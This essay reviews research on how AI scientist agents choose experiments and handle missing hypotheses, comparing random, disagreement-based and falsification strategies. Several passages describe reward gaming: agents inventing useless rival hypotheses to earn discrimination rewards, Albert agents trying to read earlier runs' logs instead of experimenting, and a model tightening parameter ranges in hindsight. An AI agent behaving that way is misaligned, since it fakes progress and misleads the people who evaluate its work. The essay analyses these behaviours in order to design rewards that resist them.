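| Strategy | Error on the agents' own data | Error on the whole world |
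|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | −431 | +720 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement and falsification | −282 | +582 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

These numbers are in the simulation's own units, so they are mainly useful for comparing the strategies. Seeking disagreement worsened results a little over half as much as seeking confirmation did. Random choice was also best or tied for best at every stage from 50 to 300 observations, and it still did best when the agents started with good theories.

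Dubova and colleagues' explanation is that theory-driven agents collect narrow data. They keep returning to parts of the world that are easier to describe, so their theories fit what they have seen and misrepresent the rest. Novelty-seekers instead collect too many unusual cases. Dubova calls the result of the theory-driven strategies "an illusion of progress" in the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026).

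Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, tested the claim on more realistic subject matter. They used four established models of human behaviour as the hidden truth and had software describe each one with logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting choices. One strategy fitted two versions of the regression, with and without interactions between the factors, and picked the experiments with the largest squared difference between their predictions, which is Hunter and Reiner's score. It did significantly worse than random choice on a task about sorting objects and on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word. Another strategy, seeking falsification, beat random choice on a task about choosing between lotteries.

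### Objections to the simulation

The disagreement strategy in Dubova and colleagues' study is weaker than the scores that statisticians use. The agents sample near observations they already have instead of searching the whole space for the experiment on which two theories differ most. Only their occasional random choices are meant to take them elsewhere.

The main test also favours the random agents, because the data they collect resemble the representative sample used to grade them. And an autoencoder mostly summarises the cases it has seen, so it has little basis for predicting others, whereas a physical law worked out from a narrow range of experiments can hold far outside that range.

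Jessica Hullman points out in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* that researchers can't sample at random without some idea of the space they are sampling from, and that this idea is itself a kind of theory. The simulated agents are told which properties exist, but a biologist has no list of all possible experiments on yeast. One reader of Hullman's post objected that the goal of science is useful accuracy, even if that means giving up some useless accuracy.

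Another reader described a real case that supports Dubova and colleagues. Economists once disagreed about whether Nash equilibrium, a standard prediction in game theory, describes how people actually play. Each side kept getting results that supported its view because it chose games that suited that view. This led to the idea of testing the prediction on randomly selected games.

Dubova wrote in reply to Hullman's post that the team had expected falsification and crucial experiments to do best, and had looked for a setting in which they did but found none. But she told the Santa Fe Institute that it is too early for scientists to abandon designed experiments.

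### Systems that gain from disagreement

*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) found a large advantage for seeking disagreement. Its system tries to work out how a simulated learner makes decisions. The learner repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which may give a reward. An experiment is a table that fixes in advance which options will give a reward on each trial. One of the two learners uses Q-learning, keeping a running value for each option and adjusting it after each reward. The other, a leaky actor-critic, compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards and adjusts preferences that fade over time.

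ATLAS starts with two random experiments and then repeats the following cycle:

1. It trains 128 small neural networks on all the data so far, with different penalties for complexity, so that they represent different explanations.
2. It selects a few of them, usually favouring those that best predict data held back from training.
3. It searches for the experiment on which the selected networks disagree most, by changing one entry of the reward table at a time from 128 random starting points.
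4. It runs that experiment on the learner and adds the result to the data.

To measure disagreement, the software simulates each network's choices and calculates how much more probable they are under that network than under another. If ℓᵢⱼ is the average log probability that network j gives to choices simulated from network i, the score is:

score = average of (ℓᵢᵢ − ℓᵢⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j

Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so this score ranks experiments exactly as Box and Hill's does when all the rivals have equal credence.

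The researchers compared the experiments ATLAS chose with experiments that used random rewards and with a design common among experts, in which reward probabilities drift over time. They fitted the final models in the same way each time, so only the experiments differed. After 100 experiments, the ATLAS models predicted behaviour in new experiments almost as well as models built on 1,000 random ones. They also had the correct structure for both learners, a Q-learner and an actor-critic, in all eight runs, meaning that they tracked the right quantities and connected them correctly. With random rewards, it took 1,000 experiments to reach that level. The expert design also took 1,000 for the Q-learner and never reached it for the actor-critic. The new experiments used drifting rewards, so the test was, if anything, closer to the expert design than to the experiments ATLAS chose.

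Kabra and colleagues also compared their system with random choice on 45 simulated gene networks. Each experiment raises or lowers the activity of chosen genes to help find out which genes switch which others on or off. With 20 experiments per network, the system recovered 31.1% of the networks exactly (about 14), compared with 2.2% (about one) for random sampling. The choice of experiments may not explain the whole gap, because the system also uses language models to suggest networks. A better test removed only the part that uses the hypotheses to choose experiments, and performance fell substantially on all three of the study's sets of tasks.

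The other two sets, on altered laws of physics and on enzyme reactions, included a method that seeks disagreement among a fixed list of mechanisms. The table shows how often each method found the correct form of the law.

| Method | Physics | Enzymes |
|---|---|---|
| Equation-fitting software, with experiments that don't depend on earlier results | 24.1% | 7.9% |
| Disagreement among a fixed list of mechanisms | 11.1% | 31.6% |
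| Disagreement among mechanisms that language models propose and revise | 67.6% | 35.1% |

Using the fixed list to seek disagreement did better than the non-adaptive method on enzymes and worse on physics. Even on enzymes, it solved 77.8% of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, while Kabra and colleagues' system solved 42.9% of the hard ones. That system's figures may be somewhat inflated, because its software could keep an equation from midway through a run if it scored clearly better against the true law, and a real laboratory has no such score. The simulated experiments in the main comparisons also had no noise. When the researchers added moderate noise, the share of gene networks that were recovered exactly dropped sharply.

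Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, studied when during an investigation it helps to choose experiments that discriminate between hypotheses. Their simulated agent has to discover a rule about three coloured balls. If the middle ball is red, the correct answer is the colour of the left ball. If it is green, the answer is green, and if it is blue, the answer is the colour of the right ball. The agent can look at only one ball at a time, and it learns whether each answer it gives is correct. It starts with 81 equally probable rules, including the true one, and commits to a rule when the odds in favour of that rule reach about nine million to one.

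The agent can seek information about the colours it hasn't seen, about how often each combination of colours and answers is correct, and about which rule is true. It needed 19.4 trials on average to find the rule when it sought all three kinds of information, and 28.5 when it sought only the first. When it sought none and behaved at random, it failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half the games.

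In one game that Friston and colleagues examined closely, the agent could eliminate most of the rules without seeking information about which rule was true, but after 32 trials it still couldn't decide between the last two. This suggests that a discrimination reward matters most once few plausible rivals remain, though a single game is weak evidence. In one of 64 games, the agent committed to a wrong rule after six trials, even with the very high threshold.

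### Why the results differ

Seeking disagreement can fail with one list of candidate theories and succeed with another. Suppose, in an invented example, that the effect of a drug at dose d, between 0 and 10, is d × (10 − d) / 25. The effect is zero at both ends of the range and reaches 1 at a dose of 5. The agent has two candidate theories, a flat line and a sloping straight line. The gap between these lines is always widest at one end of the range, so an agent that seeks disagreement measures only at 0 and 10.

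Both measurements give zero, so both candidates fit the data perfectly by predicting no effect at any dose, but their average squared error over the whole range is 0.53. An agent that picks doses at random would settle on a flat line at about 0.67, with an error of 0.09 both on its own data and over the whole range. As in Dubova and colleagues' simulation, the agent with the better fit to its own data has the worse theory.

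Suppose the agent also has a third candidate, a symmetrical curve that is zero at both ends and has an unknown height in the middle. The agent measures at a dose of 5, where this curve differs most from the flat line. The result is 1, so the agent has found the exact curve with three measurements.

The studies probably conflict largely because their candidates differed in quality. Friston and colleagues' list contained the true rule, and one of ATLAS's developers had already helped to test its type of network on both kinds of learner. Musslick and colleagues checked only that logistic regression could reproduce the basic effects of their four models. Revising the list also helps. ATLAS trains new networks in every cycle, and AutoCog similarly replaces its weaker theory. In contrast, the fixed list of mechanisms failed on every hard enzyme task.

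The number of possible experiments also matters. The object-sorting task in Musslick and colleagues' study had only 4,096 possible conditions, and each simulation ran about 500 tests, so random choice could cover the space fairly evenly. An ATLAS experiment with 100 trials would have 2²⁰⁰ possible reward tables. Random choice is a poor way to search a space of that size if few of the experiments are informative. If only one yeast experiment in a thousand could separate H1 from H2, an agent choosing at random would need a thousand experiments, on average, to find one.

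Finally, the ranking of the two strategies can reverse depending on how success is measured. In Dubova and colleagues' study, seeking disagreement looked better than random choice when measured on the agents' own data. Anyone evaluating a discrimination reward therefore needs new experiments that the agent didn't choose.

### Mixing the two

Dubova and colleagues' agents chose 10% of their experiments at random and the rest by disagreement, but this compromise wasn't enough. The drug example suggests why. The table gives long-run averages for an agent that has only the two straight-line candidates and fits them to all its data together.

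| Share of doses chosen at random | Predicted effect at every dose | Error on the agent's own data | Error over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Choosing a tenth of the doses at random barely improves the theory, because the other nine tenths of the data outweigh them. The random doses are more useful as a separate test. The agent's error on them alone is 0.45, about nine times its error on all its data. A gap that large gives the designers evidence that the candidates are poor, even though the overall fit looks good.

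The random share should also slow progress only slightly. In ATLAS's best results, one chosen experiment was worth about ten random ones. If the experiments' contributions add up at that rate, replacing 10 of 100 chosen experiments with random ones would reduce progress by about 9%.

Choosing experiments at random also gives some protection against weak rivals, if software makes the draw and the agent earns no reward for it. In the yeast example, an honest agent runs experiment A and expects to gain 0.119 bits of information about H1 and H2. An agent that has added S to its list runs B and learns nothing about H1 or H2. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B would gain 0.06 bits on average, which is worse than rewarding discrimination when the agent is honest, but better than rewarding it when the agent exploits the reward.

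## What happens when the true theory is not on the list

An agent whose only candidate hypotheses were a flat line and a sloping line could not have found the drug's curved effect, whichever doses it tested. The missing curve is easy to see because the example is invented, but scientists usually can't tell which hypotheses their own lists are missing, and the history of biology suggests that the gaps can be large.

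### Theories nobody has thought of

Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals but, as Duhem objected, they can never be sure they have listed every rival. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2006) argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted the evidence of their day. Stanford concludes that even the most successful current theories probably have such alternatives.

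One of Stanford's cases is pangenesis, the theory of heredity that Charles Darwin published in 1868. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the same parts in the offspring, so a parent's nose helps cause the child's nose. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that both noses might have a common cause, such as inherited material that passes down the generations and builds a nose in each body. Modern genetics is a theory of that kind.

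Francis Galton tested his cousin Darwin's theory of pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours, and the offspring showed no effect. Darwin answered that he had never said the hereditary particles travel in the blood. The experiment counted somewhat against pangenesis, but it didn't supply another theory.

The main reply to Stanford is that biologists know about this danger. Inference to the best explanation means accepting a theory because it explains the evidence better than its known rivals do. *Presume It Not* re-examines the same nineteenth-century research and argues that biologists avoid such inferences where possible and otherwise make modest claims. Darwin, for example, called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis".

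This reply does more to defend biologists than their lists of hypotheses, since it accepts that beating the known rivals is only weak evidence that a hypothesis is true. It also relies on modesty about whether the list is complete, but credences that add up to 1 over the listed hypotheses leave no probability for an unlisted one. The problem is less serious for narrow questions. Whether arginine changes yeast's resistance to caffeine has only two answers, and both are easy to list. The possible explanations for such a change are much harder to list in full.

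### Becoming certain of a wrong hypothesis

Suppose that H1 and H2 are both wrong about how the yeast resists caffeine, and that H3, the third explanation from the discussion of fixed lists, is true. A positive result in experiment A has a probability of 0.7 under H1 and 0.3 under H2. Its real probability, under H3, is 0.55.

The agent lists only H1 and H2, with credence 0.5 each. By Bayes' rule, every positive result multiplies the odds on H1 by 7/3 and every negative result divides them by 7/3. The table shows what happens if exactly 55% of the results are positive.

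| Runs of A | Positive results | Odds on H1 against H2 | Credence in H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 11 | 5.4 to 1 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 22 | 30 to 1 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 55 | 4,800 to 1 | 0.9998 |

The agent's credence shifts towards the hypothesis whose predictions are closer to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. H1 is 0.072 bits away and H2 is 0.194 bits away, so each run adds an average of 0.122 bits of evidence for H1. More data therefore make the agent more certain of H1, even though H1 is false.

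Yet H1 fits badly. If it were true, 100 runs would give 55 or fewer positive results only about once in a thousand. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this, because it compares H1 only with H2, which fits even worse. If H3 had been on the list with equal initial credence, it would have ended at 0.993.

Even if the real probability were exactly 0.5, so that H1 and H2 were equally far from the truth, the agent would still tend to become confident in one of them. Chance would usually produce a few more results of one kind than the other, and after 100 runs the agent would give one hypothesis a credence above 0.96 about three times in four.

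The agent now has no reason to look further. Another run of A has an expected information gain (EIG) of about 0.0001 bits. Experiment D would expose the mistake quickly, because a positive result has a probability of 0.9 under H3 and 0.1 under the other two hypotheses. But the agent gets no reward for running D while H3 is missing from the list.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, prove that this blind spot can last forever. In their example, a theory has one adjustable number, which affects the first of two experiments but not the second. The first experiment always offers some information about the number and the second offers none, so an agent that maximises its next information gain repeats the first indefinitely. If the theory is wrong only about the second experiment, the agent never finds out.

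### Testing whether the whole list has failed

Ma and colleagues built a system that looks for such errors in simulated systems that change over time. It starts with an equation that may lack a mechanism, such as an outside force, a delay or an effect that levels off. It then proposes a change to the equation and an experiment in which that change should matter. It scores the pair by how far the changed equation's predictions are from the closest predictions the current equation can make. As in KL-optimality, it may refit the current equation's parameters, but it must use the same values in every experiment.

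That restriction affects whether data can refute a theory. Suppose a theory says that a quantity is the same in two conditions but doesn't say how large it is, and the true values differ by two standard deviations of the noise. Measurements in only one condition can never refute the theory, because the quantity can be set to whatever value fits them. Splitting the measurements equally between the conditions gives an average of 0.72 bits of evidence against the theory per measurement. When Ma and colleagues refitted the equation separately for each experiment, the system identified 70.5% of mechanisms, down from 89.5%.

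The system rejects an equation by a method similar to POPPER's e-values. Before each result, it commits to an alternative prediction. It then divides the probability these predictions gave to all the results so far by the probability under the current equation, whose parameters are chosen in hindsight to fit best. If the current equation is correct, this ratio has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, the threshold at which the system rejects its first equation. In tests where the first equation was adequate, the system wrongly rejected it 2.1% of the time.

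Ma and colleagues compared several methods on 400 simulated systems, with up to 32 experiments each.

| Method | Exact mechanism found | Models fitted per system |
|---|---|---|
| Spread experiments evenly | 47.0% | 38 |
| Seek disagreement among the candidates | 57.8% | 41 |
| Use a long fixed list of mechanisms | 77.0% | 422 |
| Test the equation, but choose changes and experiments separately | 79.5% | 68 |
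| Test the equation, and choose changes and experiments together | 89.5% | 46 |

Using a longer list helped a lot, but it still found fewer mechanisms than the full method and required fitting about nine times as many models.

The researchers also created 200 systems with mechanisms that none of the permitted changes could express, such as sudden switches. The full method correctly reported that its options were insufficient in 88% of these cases and accepted a wrong model in 5.5%. When changes and experiments were chosen separately, the figures were 70% and 14%. So the full method can often detect that none of its options can express the true mechanism, at least in simulations with known kinds of noise.

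### Asking for new candidates, or refusing to choose

Murphy used 57 simulated chemical reactions to measure how much it helps Model Discovery Agent to request new laws when its old ones fit poorly. Nine reactions followed laws on a starting list, and the other 48 followed more complicated laws that were not on it. After 15 measurements, the version that could add laws passed the accuracy test in 33.3 percentage points more runs than a version restricted to the starting list. The difference was 39.6 points on the 48 unlisted laws and zero on the nine listed ones, where both versions passed every time.

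The comparison covers proposals made at the start as well as those made after a poor fit, so it doesn't show how much the later requests contributed. The trigger for those requests uses the median error, which one bad prediction barely affects. If an equation fits nineteen results and fails completely on the twentieth, the system may not request alternatives, although that failure could be the most important result. The system also gives no credence to equations that nobody has proposed.

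Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, take a more cautious approach. Their system, Cartograph, names a winning model only if it has a clear lead over the others and its errors are small enough in absolute terms. It checks the errors after every experiment, so it can withdraw a conclusion it has already announced.

The researchers gave the system three models of how a swallowed drug passes through the body, and tested it on three drugs that behaved in ways none of the models could represent. One of these drugs circulated between the liver and the gut. In all three cases, the system selected a model early and withdrew that choice as more data arrived. For a fourth drug, which a model on the list could represent, it kept its choice throughout.

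| True behaviour of the drug | On the list? | Final error score | Final decision at a limit of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rate changes over time | No | 0.340 | No winner |
| Removal levels off at high doses | No | 0.260 | No winner |
| Drug circulates between liver and gut | No | 0.325 | No winner |
| Slight variation on a listed model | Yes | 0.134 | Winner named |

The second drug only narrowly exceeded the limit. With a limit of 0.30, the system would have named a wrong winner for that drug, and with 0.35, for all three drugs. A simpler method, which checked how uncertain the best model was about its own predictions, missed all three failures because a model can make confident predictions that are wrong.

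Shah and Kartik also applied the error check to 40 published claims from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes new materials. People who later re-analysed the data confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. The check flagged all four inconclusive claims, but it also flagged four of the confirmed ones, so half of its warnings were false alarms. Four cases are too few to establish a detection rate, because a check that caught only half of all doubtful claims would still catch four out of four one time in sixteen.

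A poor fit can mean that a theory is missing or that the measurements are wrong. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from physics. In 1998, two teams set out to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down and found that it was speeding up, so the standard model was incomplete. In 2011, neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light because of faulty timing equipment. An agent that responds to every poor fit with a new theory would sometimes be trying to explain an equipment fault.

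A good fit doesn't prove that the list is complete either. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues point out that a model can pass every available test and still describe the wrong mechanism. All three systems detect a gap in the list only when the existing hypotheses predict badly, whereas Stanford worries mainly about alternatives that fit the existing evidence as well as the accepted theory does.

### Bad hypotheses or bad experiments?

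How much agents need new hypotheses depends on why they fail. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes trials of an agent called Albert at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Albert has separate roles for proposing hypotheses, choosing which to test, and carrying out the experiment. The team placed it in five simulated worlds, each with about five rules that differ from Earth's.

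Each language model had three runs in each world, and only the best one counted. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the worlds based on ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three, and there were some rules that no model found. Rowstron and Chadha say that separate roles often let them tell whether a failure came from poor hypotheses, a poor choice of experiment or something else, but they don't publish counts. *Numberwang*, an informal pilot from late 2024, reports that success at finding rules about lists of numbers sometimes depended on whether the model's first hypotheses included one close to the truth.

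In Murphy's chemistry results, letting the system add laws cut its prediction error after 15 measurements to about a seventeenth. Choosing experiments by disagreement instead of at random cut the error to about a third. The comparison is rough because the second figure comes from only 12 of the reactions, and it favours adding hypotheses because most laws in the benchmark were missing from the starting list. Still, when the starting list is poor, improving it can reduce error more than choosing better experiments.

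The reward is hard to design whether or not the agent can add hypotheses. If it can't add H3, it may end up certain of H1, and training on a narrow list can also make its questions worse, as the mammals-only experiment showed. If it can add H3, it can also add S, the hypothesis that yeast cannot live on sugar, and collect a reward for refuting it. Allowing additions only once H1 and H2 predict poorly would keep S out until then, but it would also keep out a good new theory. After that, both S and H3 could enter.

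### Paying for new rivals by their predictions

One compromise is to let the agent propose any rival but pay for it only after it predicts fresh data better than the existing hypotheses do. Until then, the rival has no effect on the discrimination reward, so adding S leaves the useless experiment B with a score of zero. The new rival's lead is:

lead = log₂ P(new results | new rival) − log₂ P(new results | best existing hypothesis)

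The agent must state the new rival's predictions before each experiment. "Best" means the listed hypothesis that turns out to fit the new results best, which gives the old hypotheses the benefit of hindsight. The table shows the average change in the lead if H3 is true and, like H1 and H2, predicts growth in B with probability 0.99.

| New rival | Fresh experiment | Average change in lead per run, in bits |
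|---|---|---|
| S | B | −6.5 |
| S | A | +0.065 |
| H3 | A | +0.072 |
| H3 | D | +2.5 |

Giving H3 a lead of 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, would take about 140 runs of A but only about four runs of D. The agent therefore has a reason to run D that the discrimination reward on H1 and H2 doesn't provide.

S does surprisingly well in A because its vague prediction of 0.5 is closer to the true 0.55 than H1's prediction of 0.7 is. After 100 runs with 55 positive results, S would be 6.5 bits ahead of H1. One culture growing on sugar would wipe out that lead. An agent that could choose all the tests would avoid sugar, so it shouldn't choose all of the fresh experiments. Designers could draw some at random, or use experiments that other researchers need anyway.

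Old data should only rule out rivals, as the records of yeast growing on sugar rule out S, and never earn them a reward, because the agent can tailor a hypothesis to results it has already seen. Murphy describes a subtle form of this, in which a language model sees the data and then narrows a parameter's allowed range to a hundredth of its width around the best value. This can raise the equation's evidence by a factor of up to 100. Murphy suggests fixing such ranges in advance or judging them only on later data. The agent must also be unable to access the later data. In early trials of Albert, agents sometimes tried to read the logs of previous runs instead of doing their own experiments.

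Agents could still submit thousands of rivals in the hope that one gets lucky. Albert's scoring would permit something similar, since it doesn't subtract points for wrong rules. A small fee per rival would discourage this. Suppose a rival earns 10 points when its odds against the best existing hypothesis reach 1,000 to 1. If one of the existing hypotheses is true, a false rival has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching those odds, so it earns at most 0.01 points on average. With a fee of 0.02 points, the agent would lose points on average by submitting it. Proposing an unlikely theory that the agent considers serious would still be worthwhile, because a 1% chance of 10 points is worth 0.1 points.

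That guarantee no longer holds when every existing hypothesis is wrong, which is the case the reward is meant for. A false rival can then win by being less wrong than the others. The agent could copy H1, replace its prediction of 0.7 with the observed frequency of 0.55, and earn the reward without explaining anything. Requiring good predictions in several kinds of experiment would make this harder, as would penalizing complexity.

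Ma and colleagues came closest to testing this compromise in how they trained their system. It learned first from a search program's best attempts, then from a reward for predicting data collected after each investigation, minus penalties for complexity and cost. Training raised the share of mechanisms it identified from 78.8% to 89.5%. But the system chose from a fixed menu of changes and couldn't write a hypothesis like S, so the result doesn't show whether such a reward would stop an agent from writing weak rivals.

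The reward also comes late, so it loses some of the early feedback that makes discrimination rewards attractive. A theory that makes the same predictions as the accepted one for every experiment run so far gets no reward. In 1868, a common-cause theory of heredity would have got none for explaining why children resemble their parents, because pangenesis explained that too. It would have had to wait for a breeding experiment where the two theories predicted different results.
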